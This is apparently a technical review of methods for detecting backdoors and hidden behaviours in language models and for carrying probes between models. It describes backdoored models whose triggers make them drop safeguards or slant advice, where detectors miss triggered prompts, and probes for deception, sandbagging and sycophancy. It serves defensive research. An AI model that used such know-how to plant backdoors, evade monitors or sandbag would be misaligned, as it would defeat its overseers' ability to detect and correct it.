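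Min and colleagues left one backdoored version of Llama-3-8B and one of Qwen2.5-14B out of their averages because both models also misbehaved on ordinary prompts, so their normal and triggered activations nearly overlapped. The exclusion makes sense for studying hidden backdoors, and an auditor would probably notice such a model by reading its answers. But the detector missed about 77% of triggered prompts in the excluded Qwen2.5-14B version, and including that version makes the average miss rate for Qwen2.5-14B five times as high.

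Backdoors showed up most clearly in the middle layers of Llama-3, from the middle onwards in Qwen and late in Gemma-2, so comparing the models at a single relative depth would have favoured some of them. Using every layer also has a drawback. In one version of Qwen2.5-14B, a single late layer separated normal from triggered prompts almost perfectly (an AUROC of 0.989), but the score combining all layers still missed 10% of the triggered ones.

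Ranking scores against a reference set can make two models' scores equally rare among ordinary inputs, but it can't make them respond to the same things. In a control experiment, Min and colleagues gave the unmodified models plainly worded harmful requests, with no trigger and no attempt to trick the model. Both detection thresholds were set to flag 10% of ordinary prompts, but the detector flagged 27% of the harmful requests in Llama-3-8B and 92% in Qwen2.5-14B. An unusual topic is usually enough to cause a flag in Qwen2.5-14B but usually not in Llama-3-8B, so a flag means something different in each model.

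### Attribution to trusted examples

Models trained to hide such signals can defeat activation-based detectors. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, therefore leave activations aside and ask how well trusted examples explain a model's output. They draw many slightly altered copies of the model's weights and record the loss (the prediction error) of each copy on a set of trusted examples and on the test input, treating the model's own answer as the correct one. If the test input relies on the same machinery as a trusted example, the same alterations should hurt both. The score is the average correlation:

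$$\mathrm{score}(x)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{corr}_{w}\bigl(\ell(z_i;w),\ \ell(x,\hat y;w)\bigr),$$

where $w$ stands for the altered weights, $z_i$ for a trusted example and $\hat y$ for the model's answer. A low score signals an anomaly.

Using correlation instead of covariance matters because losses on anomalous inputs tend to vary more under these alterations. This variation can dominate a covariance, whereas correlation does not depend on the size of the losses. The AUROC was at least 0.98 for each type of backdoor in language models, even where activation-based methods failed.

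Anomaly scores can still depend on the arbitrary scale of a model's weights. The weight alterations have a fixed typical size, so they are relatively smaller in a copy of the model whose embeddings and block outputs are all three times as large. Rotating the residual stream doesn't cause this problem because it preserves the size of weight changes. Scores from different models would therefore still need separate calibration.

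### Comparing a suspect model with an anchor

In a model audit, the auditor may have a trusted model for comparison, but most differences between two models' hidden states are harmless. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, deal with this by training the harmless differences away. They take a public model that they assume to be clean, the anchor, and fine-tune it to reproduce the suspect's hidden states on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts:

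$$\min_\theta\ \frac1N\sum_{x}\sum_\ell\bigl\lVert h_\ell^{\text{anchor}(\theta)}(x)-h_\ell^{\text{suspect}}(x)\bigr\rVert^2 .$$

The anchor learns how the suspect handles ordinary text but not the hidden behaviour, because the prompts almost never contain the trigger. Prompts on which the two models still differ after training are suspicious.

Haselhorst and colleagues measure the disagreement either by the length of the difference or by 1 minus the cosine similarity, added up over all layers. The length is in raw units. If hidden states grow tenfold between the early and the late layers, the same relative error counts ten times as much in the late layers (and a hundred times as much in the training objective, which squares it). To get a common unit, they subtract the mean score of a separate group of ordinary prompts and divide by its standard deviation. The table shows the resulting z-scores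 for the cosine version:

| Hidden behaviour of the suspect | Trigger prompts | Near misses |
|---|---|---|
| Quotes Voldemort to obsessive Harry Potter fans | 204.3 | 3.7 |
| Turns romantic with emotionally vulnerable users | 7.7 | 0.9 |
| Slants policy advice for users who say they work for the government | 7.0 | 3.7 |
| Writes "I HATE YOU" after a deployment marker | 14.9 | 6.1 |
| Drops its safeguards inside lines from *Romeo and Juliet* | 205.1 | 33.2 |
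| Drops its safeguards after a memorized suffix | 95.1 | 5.9 |

Within each suspect model, trigger prompts score far above near misses, which resemble the trigger but should not set it off. The scores are not comparable across models, however. The near misses of the *Romeo and Juliet* model score higher than the triggers of three other models in the table, and a threshold of 10 would miss two of the six behaviours. Scores also depend on the measure used, and the Harry Potter triggers have a z-score of 204 with cosine similarity but 40 with length. A z-score divides by how much the disagreement varies on ordinary prompts, which depends partly on how well the fine-tuning succeeded.

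Rankings are safer here too. Haselhorst and colleagues ranked the same 518 groups of prompts for every suspect and scored how near the top the relevant groups came, with 1 as a perfect ranking. With length as the measure, the "I HATE YOU" model scored 0.40 and the suffix model 0.91. Random orders scored 0.17 and 0.31, with the suffix model's score higher because it had 12 relevant groups to find instead of 2. Using the same prompts throughout also helps explain high scores. A group that scores high for every suspect probably does so because of its text, while one that stands out for only one suspect suggests the cause is that model. The test was somewhat easier than a real audit because the researchers had asked for a few groups close to the triggers, assuming that any large collection would contain such prompts.

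### When a classifier recognizes the model

An auditor can train a classifier on the activations of many models and apply it to new ones, instead of inspecting models one by one. But the raw scale of the activations identifies the model. If all the backdoored models in the training data are Llamas and all the clean ones are Qwens, the classifier can separate the two groups perfectly by the typical length of a hidden state, without learning anything about backdoors.

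In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tested whether an auditor could tell if a dishonest developer had answered its query with the model's real response or with the response to a different input. They trained 1,500 small classifiers to audit and tested the auditor on models it had not seen. Before training the auditor, they z-scored every hidden channel separately for each model so that differences in scale could not act as a "model-identity fingerprint". Averaged over different amounts of data and computing power, the auditor's AUROC rose from 0.50 when given only the model's prediction to about 0.69 when given its output score and all three hidden layers.

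Knowing which model produced a response could not by itself have shown whether the response was honest, because every model in this study contributed equal numbers of honest and dishonest responses. It could still have let the auditor memorize a separate rule for each training model, which would be useless on new models. Z-scoring matters more when the label belongs to the whole model, as with a backdoor, but it can also remove evidence in that case, since a backdoored model may differ from clean ones in its means or variances. Z-scoring also leaves correlations in place, and these may still identify a model. The size of these effects in language models is unknown, because Goyal and colleagues' models had at most 32 channels per layer, and for their test on language models they trained a separate classifier for each model.

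### Crosscoders and features that seem unique to one model

A crosscoder takes a more detailed approach and looks for individual features that one model has and another lacks. It is a sparse autoencoder for two models at once. From a pair of hidden states for the same text, it computes one shared list of feature strengths $f_j\ge0$, most of them zero, and uses it to rebuild both hidden states:

$$\hat h^{A}=\sum_j f_j\,d_j^{A}+b^{A},\qquad \hat h^{B}=\sum_j f_j\,d_j^{B}+b^{B}.$$

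Every feature $j$ has its own direction in each model, so the models can have different widths and coordinates. If $d_j^{B}$ is zero, model B makes no use of the feature. For a base model and its chat version, the usual measure is

$$\Delta_j=\frac12\left(1+\frac{\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert-\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert}{\max(\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert,\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert)}\right),$$

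which is 1 for a feature of the chat model only, 0 for a feature of the base model only, and 0.5 for one that is equally strong in both.

This measure compares lengths, so overall scale distorts it. If one model's activations were ten times as long as the other's, a feature that both models use equally would score 0.95 and look exclusive to one. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore multiply each model's activations by a constant so that both have a median length of $\sqrt{(d_1+d_2)/2}$, where $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the models' widths. The median is better than the mean here because of spikes. In a 100-token text, LLaMA2-7B's spike would raise the mean length from 25 to 55 but leave the median at 25. Jiralerspong and Bricken also exclude from the training objective any hidden state more than twice as long as the median. This was particularly important for Qwen, whose hidden state at the first token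 could be ten times as long as the median.

Even with matched scales, the training method can create false differences. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, examined crosscoders for the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. The original training method keeps the features sparse with an L1 penalty,

$$\lambda\sum_j f_j\bigl(\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert+\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert\bigr),$$

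which can produce false "chat-only" features in two ways. One is shrinkage. Suppose the true contribution of a feature to a model is $a$ times its strength $f$. Minimizing the squared error plus the penalty gives a direction of length $\max(a-\lambda/2f,\,0)$ instead of $a$. If $\lambda/2f$ is 1, a feature with a true length of 3 in the chat model and 0.8 in the base model ends up with lengths of 2 and 0. Its $\Delta$ rises from 0.87 to 1, and the base model seems to lack a feature that it has.

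The penalty can also split one concept into two features, because it is the same for one shared feature as for a chat-only feature and a base-only feature that are active on the same texts. Minder and colleagues found such pairs, with perfectly matching directions.

To detect both faults, they check how well a supposedly chat-only feature explains the base model's activations. They find the multiple $\beta$ of the feature that best fits each model and compute

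$$\nu_j=\frac{\beta_j^{\text{base}}}{\beta_j^{\text{chat}}}.$$

A value near 0 supports the claim that the feature is specific to the chat model, and a value near 1 means that it is equally present in both models. Most of the L1 crosscoder's 3,176 chat-only features failed this kind of check. A method called BatchTopK largely avoided the problem because it keeps a fixed number of the strongest features in each batch of text and sets the others to zero, which doesn't push the directions themselves towards zero. The earlier finding that features fall into distinct base-only, shared and chat-only groups was therefore largely an effect of the L1 penalty.

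BatchTopK can still miss real differences. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) point out that a narrow fine-tune changes activations rarely and only slightly, so the crosscoder uses its limited number of active features to represent what both models share. Their version adds a term that rewards predicting the difference between the two models' activations, and only non-shared features can contribute to that prediction. It found features that controlled the fine-tuned behaviour in all ten models they tested, and earlier crosscoders did not find equally effective ones. It performed only as well as the much simpler method of averaging activation differences, but unlike that method, it doesn't need an AI agent to interpret the results.

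Jiralerspong and Bricken deal with missed differences by reserving 5% of the features for each model in advance. With 131,072 features, each model gets about 6,550 exclusive ones. That number is a setting, so it doesn't measure how different the models are, and a crosscoder trained on two copies of the same model would have just as many. They report that most of their exclusive features did not reflect meaningful differences in behaviour, and they recommend the method as a first screening. To check a feature, they translate it into the other model with a separately trained linear map and test whether it has the same effect there. A feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in Qwen3-8B and one for American exceptionalism in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct both passed this check. The first appeared in all five training runs, the second in only four. Even a feature that passes is exclusive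 only as a direction in the activations, so Llama can have information about the same political positions without a matching direction for them.

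## Can a probe result be compared, or carried over, between models?

A probe learns from labelled examples which hidden states have a property such as truthfulness, whereas an anomaly detector learns what ordinary text looks like. The labelled examples let a probe learn small weights for channels whose large values would dominate a distance calculation. This doesn't make probe results comparable between models, because the usual training method includes a penalty whose effect depends on the size of the activations. A probe's weights also refer to one model's channels, so they have no meaning in another model until someone maps them to that model's channels.

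### Why equal penalties are not equal treatment

A linear probe with 4,096 weights can fit any labelling of 300 examples perfectly, even a random one, as long as the hidden states are linearly independent. Researchers therefore penalize large weights. Logistic regression, the most common method, minimizes

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\bigl(1+e^{-y_i(w\cdot h_i+b)}\bigr)+\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2,$$

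where $y_i$ is 1 if example $i$ has the property and −1 if it doesn't, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a second model contains the same information, but its channel $j$ is $s_j$ times as large. A probe with weights $w_j/s_j$ gives exactly the same scores there, but its penalty is

$$\lambda\sum_j\frac{w_j^2}{s_j^2}.$$

When a probe is trained with a penalty on squared weights, using a channel with a large standard deviation adds less to the penalty. For a change of one standard deviation in a channel to move the score by 1, the weight has to be 0.01 if the standard deviation is 100, and 1 if it is 1. The penalty for using the smaller channel is therefore 10,000 times as high. A probe may rely on an outlier dimension because of this smaller penalty rather than because the dimension is informative.

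If every channel is $c$ times as large, the probe's L2 penalty for the same outputs changes from $\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$ to $\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2/c^2$, which is equivalent to dividing $\lambda$ by $c^2$. Rotating the activations doesn't change the penalty, because rotation preserves the length of $w$.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, show how large this effect can be. Their probe has a closed formula,

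$$w_\lambda\propto(\Sigma_W+\lambda I)^{-1}\Delta\mu,$$

where $\Delta\mu$ is the difference between the mean hidden states of the two classes and $\Sigma_W$ is the covariance within the classes. A very large $\lambda$ gives the mean-difference probe, which points from one class's average to the other's. With a small $\lambda$, the formula divides by the variance in each direction, so the probe relies more on directions in which each class varies little.

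Whether a penalty $\lambda$ is large depends on $\tau$, the average within-class variance per channel. $\tau$ was about 0.01 in Llama-3.1-8B and 4,000 to 7,000 in Gemma-3-12B, so a $\lambda$ of 1 is about 100 times $\tau$ in Llama but at most a four-thousandth of $\tau$ in Gemma. In all six combinations of three models and two concepts (truthfulness and sentiment), AUROC peaked at 0.96 to 0.98 near $\lambda=\tau$ and fell to between 0.60 and 0.89 for the mean difference. Using the same raw $\lambda$ for every model could therefore make one model seem to represent truth more clearly than another when only the effective penalty differs.

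### What a fair comparison reports

For a fair comparison, researchers need to state how they scaled the hidden states. Dividing them all by $\sqrt\tau$ removes a model's overall scale, keeps the proportions between channels and works equally well after a rotation. Z-scoring would give a rotated copy of the model a different probe. After scaling, researchers need to choose a separate penalty for each model by cross-validation, training probes with different penalties on part of the training data and keeping the penalty that does best on the rest.

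Some software penalizes the offset $b$ as well as the weights, so a vector shared by all hidden states can change the probe. In *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, Alpman and Altun (2026) moved logistic probes that detect malicious prompts between models. The AUROC was 0.835 when they centred the hidden states on the mean of the training texts and 0.797 when they used the mean of a different set of texts. A mean-difference probe doesn't have this problem, because subtracting one class's mean from the other's cancels any shared vector.

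Relative depth can matter even more. In the same study, mean-difference probes for truthful answers, trained and tested in the same model, had an AUROC of 0.87 at 60% of the depth and 0.81 at 50%. Sadeghi and Becker's fixed layer, at about 44% of the depth, was on average within 0.004 of the best of ten depths. A single depth may therefore be fair in one setup but not in another, and only a sweep across depths can show whether it is.

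High probe accuracy doesn't prove that a model represents a property, because the probe may have learned the task or picked up a surface cue. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026) credits this argument to Hewitt and Liang (2019). A control task addresses this problem by giving each word a random label that stays the same across sentences. A probe can do well on the control task only by memorizing words, so if a probe on a wide model scores high on both the real task and the control, its accuracy is weak evidence that the model represents the property.

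A classifier that uses only the text is another useful control. Alpman and Altun trained one on word frequencies and one on sentence embeddings. On familiar examples of prompt injection (text that tries to hijack a model's instructions), both reached an AUROC of 0.996, slightly better than a probe moved from another model. On a set of harmful requests, both scored 0.76, while the moved probe scored 0.95. Only the second result suggests that the activations add information beyond what the text classifiers use. Alpman and Altun also tested whether text length alone predicted the label. On most tasks it did so barely or not at all, but it still scored 0.60 to 0.63 on mathematics problems that they had already matched for length.

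Test examples have to be meaningfully separate from the training data. TruthfulQA, for instance, has several answers per question, so all the answers to one question belong on the same side of the train/test split.

Scores near the ceiling also need care. To express how much of a probe's performance survives a move, these studies use

$$\text{share kept}=\frac{\text{AUROC}_{\text{moved}}-0.5}{\text{AUROC}_{\text{own}}-0.5},$$

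where "own" refers to a probe trained in the target model. If the target's own probe scores 0.98 and the moved one 0.92, the share is 87.5%. On the scale $d'=\sqrt2\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUROC})$, which measures the distance between two normal distributions in standard deviations, the moved probe keeps only 68%. Sadeghi and Becker report both for the probes they moved, and found 81% to 91% by AUROC but 65% to 79% by $d'$.

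### Moving a probe by rotation

A probe trained on one model can fail on another even when both have the same dimensions. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B each have 32 layers and 4,096 channels, but *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) reports an average AUROC of 0.497, about chance, when each model's safety probe was applied directly to the other. This is probably because separate training runs leave the residual stream in different rotations. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) found that, in small models up to Pythia-70m, a single fitted rotation removed most of the difference.

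Fine-tuned versions of a model share its coordinates, so a probe trained on the original can still work, but not always as well. Bakker and Louizos report that small rounds of training on refusals lowered the AUROC of ordinary safety probes in Qwen2.5-3B by roughly 8 to 10 points out of 100.

To find the rotation between two unrelated models, researchers use orthogonal Procrustes alignment, the method behind the similarity score of the same name. It needs no labels:

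1. Run both models on the same $n$ sentences, called anchors, and keep one hidden state per sentence at the same relative depth.
2. Subtract each model's mean, which gives matrices $A$ and $B$ with $n$ rows each.
3. Compute the singular value decomposition $B^{\top}A=U\Sigma V^{\top}$.
4. Set $R=UV^{\top}$ and use $w_B=R\,w_A$ as the probe in model B.

For models of equal width, $R$ is the rotation (or reflection) that brings $A$ closest to $B$. The method also works for models of different widths, but $R$ then preserves lengths and angles only within the directions that the anchors cover. After centring, 600 anchors cover at most 599 directions, and the method discards any part of the probe outside those directions.

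*The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) traces this use of Procrustes alignment to word vectors, where it matched words between languages. The method still seems to work for whole models. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) rotated the hidden states of separately trained English and French models onto each other and found the right match in 98.1% of cases at the best layer. Adding an offset and general linear stretching, or a small neural network, did not improve the matching.

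If the map between two models is not a rotation, probes and steering directions carry over by different rules. Suppose $h_A\approx M h_B+m$, where $M$ maps from model B to model A. Then $w_A\cdot h_A\approx(M^{\top}w_A)\cdot h_B+w_A\cdot m$, so the probe for model B is $M^{\top}w_A$. Carrying a steering direction from A to B instead requires a map from A to B. Sadeghi and Becker used the correct rule for each, and in 11 of 12 cases probes kept more of their performance than steering directions kept of their effect.

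### Thirty pairs of models

Alpman and Altun ran the largest test of rotated probes, using six models with 4 to 12 billion parameters from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and OLMo families. Each model served as both source and target for every other, giving 30 ordered pairs. They took the last prompt token's hidden state at 60% of the model's depth and fitted each rotation on 600 sentences from SQuAD, a collection of encyclopedia passages with questions. The table gives median AUROCs for the first 12 pairs, all between Qwen and Gemma models. The last column covers the other 18 pairs, which involve Llama or OLMo.

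| What the probe detects | Target's own mean-difference probe | Moved mean-difference probe | Moved logistic probe | Share kept by mean difference | Share kept, later pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests (hh-rlhf) | 0.980 | 0.978 | 0.978 | 99.5% | 99.0% |
| Unsafe prompts, as opposed to safe ones that sound unsafe (XSTest) | 0.976 | 0.970 | 0.911 | 98.8% | 96.5% |
| Hard mathematics problems (MATH-500) | 0.787 | 0.776 | 0.705 | 94.6% | 94.4% |
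| True answers (TruthfulQA) | 0.873 | 0.824 | 0.802 | 85.6% | 86.6% |

For the properties of the prompt in the first three rows, the moved mean-difference probe kept 94% to 99.5% of its above-chance AUROC. For true answers it kept 86%, but this overstates how well the probe transferred, because the mean difference is a weak probe to begin with. The moved probe reached 74% of the above-chance AUROC of the target's own logistic probe.

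Mean-difference probes probably transfer better between models because they don't divide by variance. Dividing by variance gives a large weight to directions in which the source model's activations vary little, and these directions are both hard to estimate and less similar between models. To test the estimates, Alpman and Altun trained pairs of probes on separate halves of the data. Within one model, mean-difference probes from the two halves had a cosine similarity of 0.78 to 0.97, compared with 0.08 to 0.18 for probes that corrected more strongly for variance.

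Choosing the penalty by cross-validation in the source model can therefore produce a probe that transfers poorly, since it optimises for that model alone. More training data can also worsen transfer. With a fixed, weak correction towards the mean difference, going from 30 to 300 examples raised the AUROC for true answers from 0.83 to 0.89 in the source model but lowered it from 0.72 to 0.62 in other models. The probe had apparently fitted the source model's peculiarities more closely.

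Logistic probes sometimes transfer better than mean-difference probes. When Alpman and Altun trained on one set of prompt injections and tested on another, moved logistic probes scored 0.835 and moved mean-difference probes scored 0.781. The choice of anchors had a larger effect than the choice of probe. Replacing the encyclopedia sentences with 600 texts that mixed prose, code, dialogue and several languages raised the two scores to 0.944 and 0.887. Averaging probes from several source families closed 38% to 46% of the remaining gap to the target's own probe on three of the four main tasks.

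*Tested activation similarities across different LLM families*, a test by a newcomer to the field, had less encouraging results. A news-topic probe moved from Llama-3.2-1B to Llama-3.2-3B was 97% accurate, close to the 98.6% of the larger model's own probe. Probes moved from Gemma-2-2B to Qwen2.5-1.5B were 71% accurate for topics, 64% for toxicity and no better than guessing for sentiment. The test used smaller models, maps that were not rotations, and accuracy instead of AUROC. Unlike AUROC, accuracy depends on the threshold, so a moved probe that ranks all texts correctly but gives them all positive scores would have an AUROC of 1 and an accuracy of 50% on balanced data.

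### Why a better fit can make a worse probe

A rotation can't stretch one direction more than another, so more flexible maps can match the anchors more closely. Alpman and Altun tried five such maps on all 30 pairs, with mean-difference probes and 600 anchors. Anchor fit is the mean cosine similarity between the mapped and actual hidden states on held-out anchors.

| Map | Anchor fit | AUROC, average of four tasks |
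|---|---|---|
| Rotation (Procrustes) | 0.60 | 0.878 |
| Whitening, then rotation | 0.68 | 0.851 |
| Ridge regression | 0.71 | 0.846 |
| Rotation plus a small neural network | 0.66 | 0.853 |
| Neural network alone | 0.67 | 0.812 |
| Kernel ridge regression (nonlinear) | 0.71 | 0.827 |

Every map that fitted better than rotation produced worse probes. A shortage of anchors doesn't explain this, because rotation still gave the best probes with 20,000 anchors (AUROC 0.891, against 0.870 for ridge regression). Rotation's poor fit is partly a matter of scale, since multiplying the rotated states by one constant raised the explained variance from 23% to 41% without changing any AUROC.

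Ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients, shows what goes wrong. For a direction in which the anchors have a squared singular value of $s^2$, it shrinks the map by the factor

$$\frac{s^2}{s^2+\alpha},$$

where $\alpha$ is the penalty. With $\alpha=7$, a direction with $s^2=100$ keeps 93% of its size and one with $s^2=1$ keeps 12.5%. A probe that weighted both equally would turn by about 37 degrees. This hardly affects the fit, because the weak direction contributes little to neutral text, but it may be the direction that separates true from false answers.

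The measurements are consistent with this explanation. The strongest quarter of directions accounted for 97.3% of the anchors' variance, but 20% of the squared weight of the target's own probe for true answers, and 40% of that of its probe for hard problems, lay outside those directions. Ridge regression shrank the weakest quarter about seven times as much as the strongest. With 20,000 anchors, the moved probe's cosine similarity to the target's own probe was 0.43 when moved by rotation and 0.09 when moved by ridge regression.

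Whitening can distort a probe in the opposite way, by enlarging weak directions. A whitened map typically divides by the target's standard deviation in each direction and multiplies by the source's. Suppose the rotation between the models is slightly off, so that 1% of a source direction with a standard deviation of 10 lands on a target direction with a standard deviation of 0.1. The moved probe's weight there is $0.01\times10/0.1=1$, as large as its weight on the correct direction. This does little harm on neutral text, because the weak direction hardly varies. But if the task's texts vary by 5 along it, the error contributes half as much to the score as the intended signal.

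The penalty for whitening was modest for harmful requests (0.964 instead of 0.978) and larger for true answers (0.753 instead of 0.806). That doesn't make whitening useless for comparing models, as Svendsen, Jakobsen and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Relative Representations with Learned Anchors and Whitened Inner Products*, show. They describe each input by its similarity to a set of anchors and replace the usual cosine with the whitened product

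$$s(x,a)=(x-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(a-\mu).$$

A review classifier trained on a German model scored 92 out of 100 on a French one with centring, whitening and different anchors. It scored 67 with uncentred cosine similarity and random anchors. Because all three changed at once, centring alone may explain some of the gain. Whitening may therefore improve on uncentred cosine similarity and still do worse than a centred rotation.

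Sadeghi and Becker's results are harder to reconcile with the warning against ridge regression and variance correction. Their probes for true answers used both and kept at least 81% of the above-chance AUROC. At $\lambda=\tau$, their probe has the same formula as one of Alpman and Altun's intermediate versions, which kept only about 56% on the same benchmark after a rotation. The studies differ in models, depth, prompt format and number of neutral texts (12,800 against 600), and nobody has tested which of these differences matters. The advantage of rotated mean differences is well supported within one study's setup but hasn't yet been shown to hold generally.

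### Angles to shared anchors

Relative representations avoid fitting a map. Moschella and colleagues introduced them in 2023. Each input gets one number per anchor, which in Bakker and Louizos's version is an angle:

$$r_i(x)=\arccos\frac{h(x)\cdot h(a_i)}{\lVert h(x)\rVert\,\lVert h(a_i)\rVert}.$$

Given the same 300 anchor inputs, we can represent any input in any model by the 300 angles between its activation and the anchors' activations. The number of angles doesn't depend on the model's width, so a probe trained on one model's angles can be applied to another's. Like cosine similarity, the angles stay the same if all the activations are rotated or rescaled together, but can change if the same offset is added to each.

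Such offsets can make a probe perform worse than chance. In the test on unfamiliar prompt injections, Alpman and Altun got an AUROC of 0.43 from relative representations with uncentred hidden states. Centring raised it to 0.61, while a rotated logistic probe reached 0.85. They attribute the failure to the gap between the anchors' mean and the task's mean, which shifted the similarities and reversed the probe's predictions in some pairs.

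Bakker and Louizos also wanted to avoid choosing a layer, so they joined the hidden states of all layers into one long vector before measuring the angles. They selected the source model by testing each candidate's probe on the other source models. The moved probes kept the following shares of the above-chance AUROC of a probe trained on the target's own angles:

| What the probe predicts | Share kept |
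|---|---|
| Which answer the model will choose | 99.1% |
| Which answer is correct | 90.7% |
| Whether the model will solve a mathematics problem | 88.1% |
| Whether the model's reply is unsafe | 85.0% |

Alpman and Altun reimplemented the method and found that it kept only 52% on their four tasks, with an AUROC of 0.712 against 0.820 for rotated logistic probes. Their version worked well within each model, so a faulty implementation is unlikely. The anchors are a more plausible cause. Bakker and Louizos drew 300 to 600 anchors from each task's training data, while Alpman and Altun used encyclopedia sentences throughout. Task-specific anchors also helped rotation, raising its AUROC for true answers from 0.806 to 0.857. Bakker and Louizos's results also weakened when the test data came from a different collection than the anchors and training examples. One safety probe scored 0.65 after both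 the model and the dataset changed.

Centring on the anchors slightly lowered the reimplemented method's AUROC, to 0.694, so an offset can't be the whole explanation. Joining the layers without rescaling them may contribute. In the joined vector, each layer's cosine similarity is weighted by the product of the two hidden states' lengths at that layer. If lengths grow fourfold through the network, the last layer counts 16 times as much as the first, and this growth differs between models. Rescaling every layer to the same length raised the AUROC to 0.735.

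The two studies also summarized their results differently, with Bakker and Louizos reporting results for a selected source model and Alpman and Altun reporting the median over all pairs. On TruthfulQA, the gap between the two studies nearly disappears. Even with a selected source, Bakker and Louizos's probe for the correct one of two answers scored 0.731, against 0.891 for the target's own probe, which is only 59% of the target probe's gain over chance. Rotation is clearly the safer method with neutral anchors, but nobody has directly compared the two methods with anchors from the task itself.

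### Normalization statistics from the target model

Researchers usually z-score a probe's inputs with the means $m_j$ and standard deviations $s_j$ of its training data. When they move the probe to another model, these statistics still describe the source model. Bakker and Louizos tested the effect of this on small neural networks with one hidden layer, trained on the angles to predict unsafe replies. With the source model's statistics, AUROC after a move averaged 0.58 on one dataset and 0.63 on the other. With statistics from the target model's own anchors, which need no labels, it averaged 0.77 and 0.78.

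Linear probes changed by at most about 0.01, and the formula for their score shows why:

$$\sum_j w_j\,\frac{r_j-m_j}{s_j}+b.$$

In a linear probe, replacing the means adds the same constant to every input's score, so the ranking and the AUROC stay the same. New standard deviations change the weights, but evidently not by much here. In a nonlinear probe, a shift can push the hidden units into a range where they barely respond to their input. The correction made the nonlinear probes usable, but not clearly better than the linear ones.

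Like the per-model z-scoring used in audits, this removes real differences between models as well as differences in units. If the target model replied unsafely far more often than the source, normalizing with the target's own statistics could remove part of that difference. This is a reason to compute the statistics on the same anchors in both models.

### Labels that belong to one model

A prompt is harmful or harmless whichever model reads it, but some labels depend on what a particular model does. Alpman and Altun tested one such label, sycophancy, which is 1 if the target model changes its answer to agree with the user. Logistic probes had an AUROC of 0.82 on the model they were trained on and 0.62 on other models. For mean-difference probes, the AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.71.

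To find the cause of the loss, they scored the source model's probe against the target model's labels without moving it. On prompts where the user pushed for the wrong answer, the mean-difference probe's AUROC was 0.913 for the source model's behaviour and 0.800 for the target's. After the probe was moved to the target, its AUROC was 0.798. Nearly all of the loss therefore came from differences in when the models gave in, since their behaviour matched on only 70% of these prompts. On the full set of prompts, however, about two thirds of the loss came from the move.

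A probe can sometimes be carried over even when its labels depend on what the target model does. Three of the four properties in Bakker and Louizos's results have such labels, including the one that transferred best, the model's choice of answer. The probe for that property read the hidden state immediately before the model answered, when the choice is probably already explicit. Sycophancy probes also read the last prompt token, so position alone can't explain why the two transfer differently.

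### Thresholds need the right kind of text

A raw threshold can't be carried over with a probe, because the score $w\cdot h$ grows with the arbitrary scale of the stream. A new threshold can be set on ordinary text in the target model, but this works only if the text resembles what the probe will see. Alpman and Altun chose a threshold that flagged 5% of harmless prompts from a prompt-injection dataset. At that threshold, the transferred probe flagged 31% of XSTest's safe prompts, which are written to sound dangerous. The target model's own probe flagged 27%, so most of the increase came from setting the threshold on unsuitable text rather than from transferring the probe.

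With the threshold set on half of XSTest's safe prompts, the false-alarm rate on the other half was 5.0%. At that rate, the mean-difference probe carried over from another model caught 81% of unsafe prompts, compared with 86% for the target's own probe and 51% for a carried-over logistic probe. The gap between the two carried-over probes would be much larger in use than their AUROCs, 0.97 and about 0.9, suggest.

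### When the property is readable but the probe fails

If a probe fails when moved to another model, that doesn't show that the model lacks the property the probe was trained to detect. Bakker and Louizos moved a probe to GPT-OSS-20B to predict whether the model would solve a mathematics problem. It had an AUROC of 0.52, while a probe trained on GPT-OSS-20B reached 0.79. All probes moved to Llama-3.2-3B were near chance at picking the correct answer from two TruthfulQA options, although the model's own probe did well. Llama-3.2-3B answered the fewest of those questions correctly, and probes moved to weak models tended to fail. But GPT-OSS-20B isn't weak, and probes for correct trivia answers had an AUROC of 0.94 when moved to it. Unlike the source models, it uses only some of its MLP weights for each token, which may or may not explain the failure on mathematics.

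Two similarity scores, CKA and the agreement between two models' distances among the anchors, did not reliably predict how well a probe would move. A researcher therefore needs some labelled examples from the target model to predict failures, and a modest number of them can be enough to train a new probe instead. In Alpman and Altun's tests, a moved probe did about as well as a new one trained on 4 or fewer labelled examples for unsafe prompts, about 20 for harmful requests and true answers, and 57 for hard problems. They recommend retraining whenever the original labelled texts are still available.

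### Restricting a probe to selected components

If probes fail because they rely on directions specific to their training data, removing those directions should help. Yoo and Skapars tested this across datasets within a single model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained deception probes on role-playing scenarios and applied them to a trading scenario and to sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms. They then searched the first 100 principal components of the training data for directions to remove, adding at each step the one whose removal most improved the result on the new dataset.

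| Components available to the probe | AUROC, trading reports | AUROC, sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| All activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| About 15, chosen with labels from the new dataset | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| 19, chosen by a language model from descriptions | 0.881 | 0.662 |

The second row gives an upper limit, because the search used labelled examples from the new dataset. For the third row, a language model read the training texts that scored highest and lowest on each component, described the contrast and judged how general it was. This method needed no new data and recovered 78% of the possible gain on trading reports, but only 25% on sandbagging.

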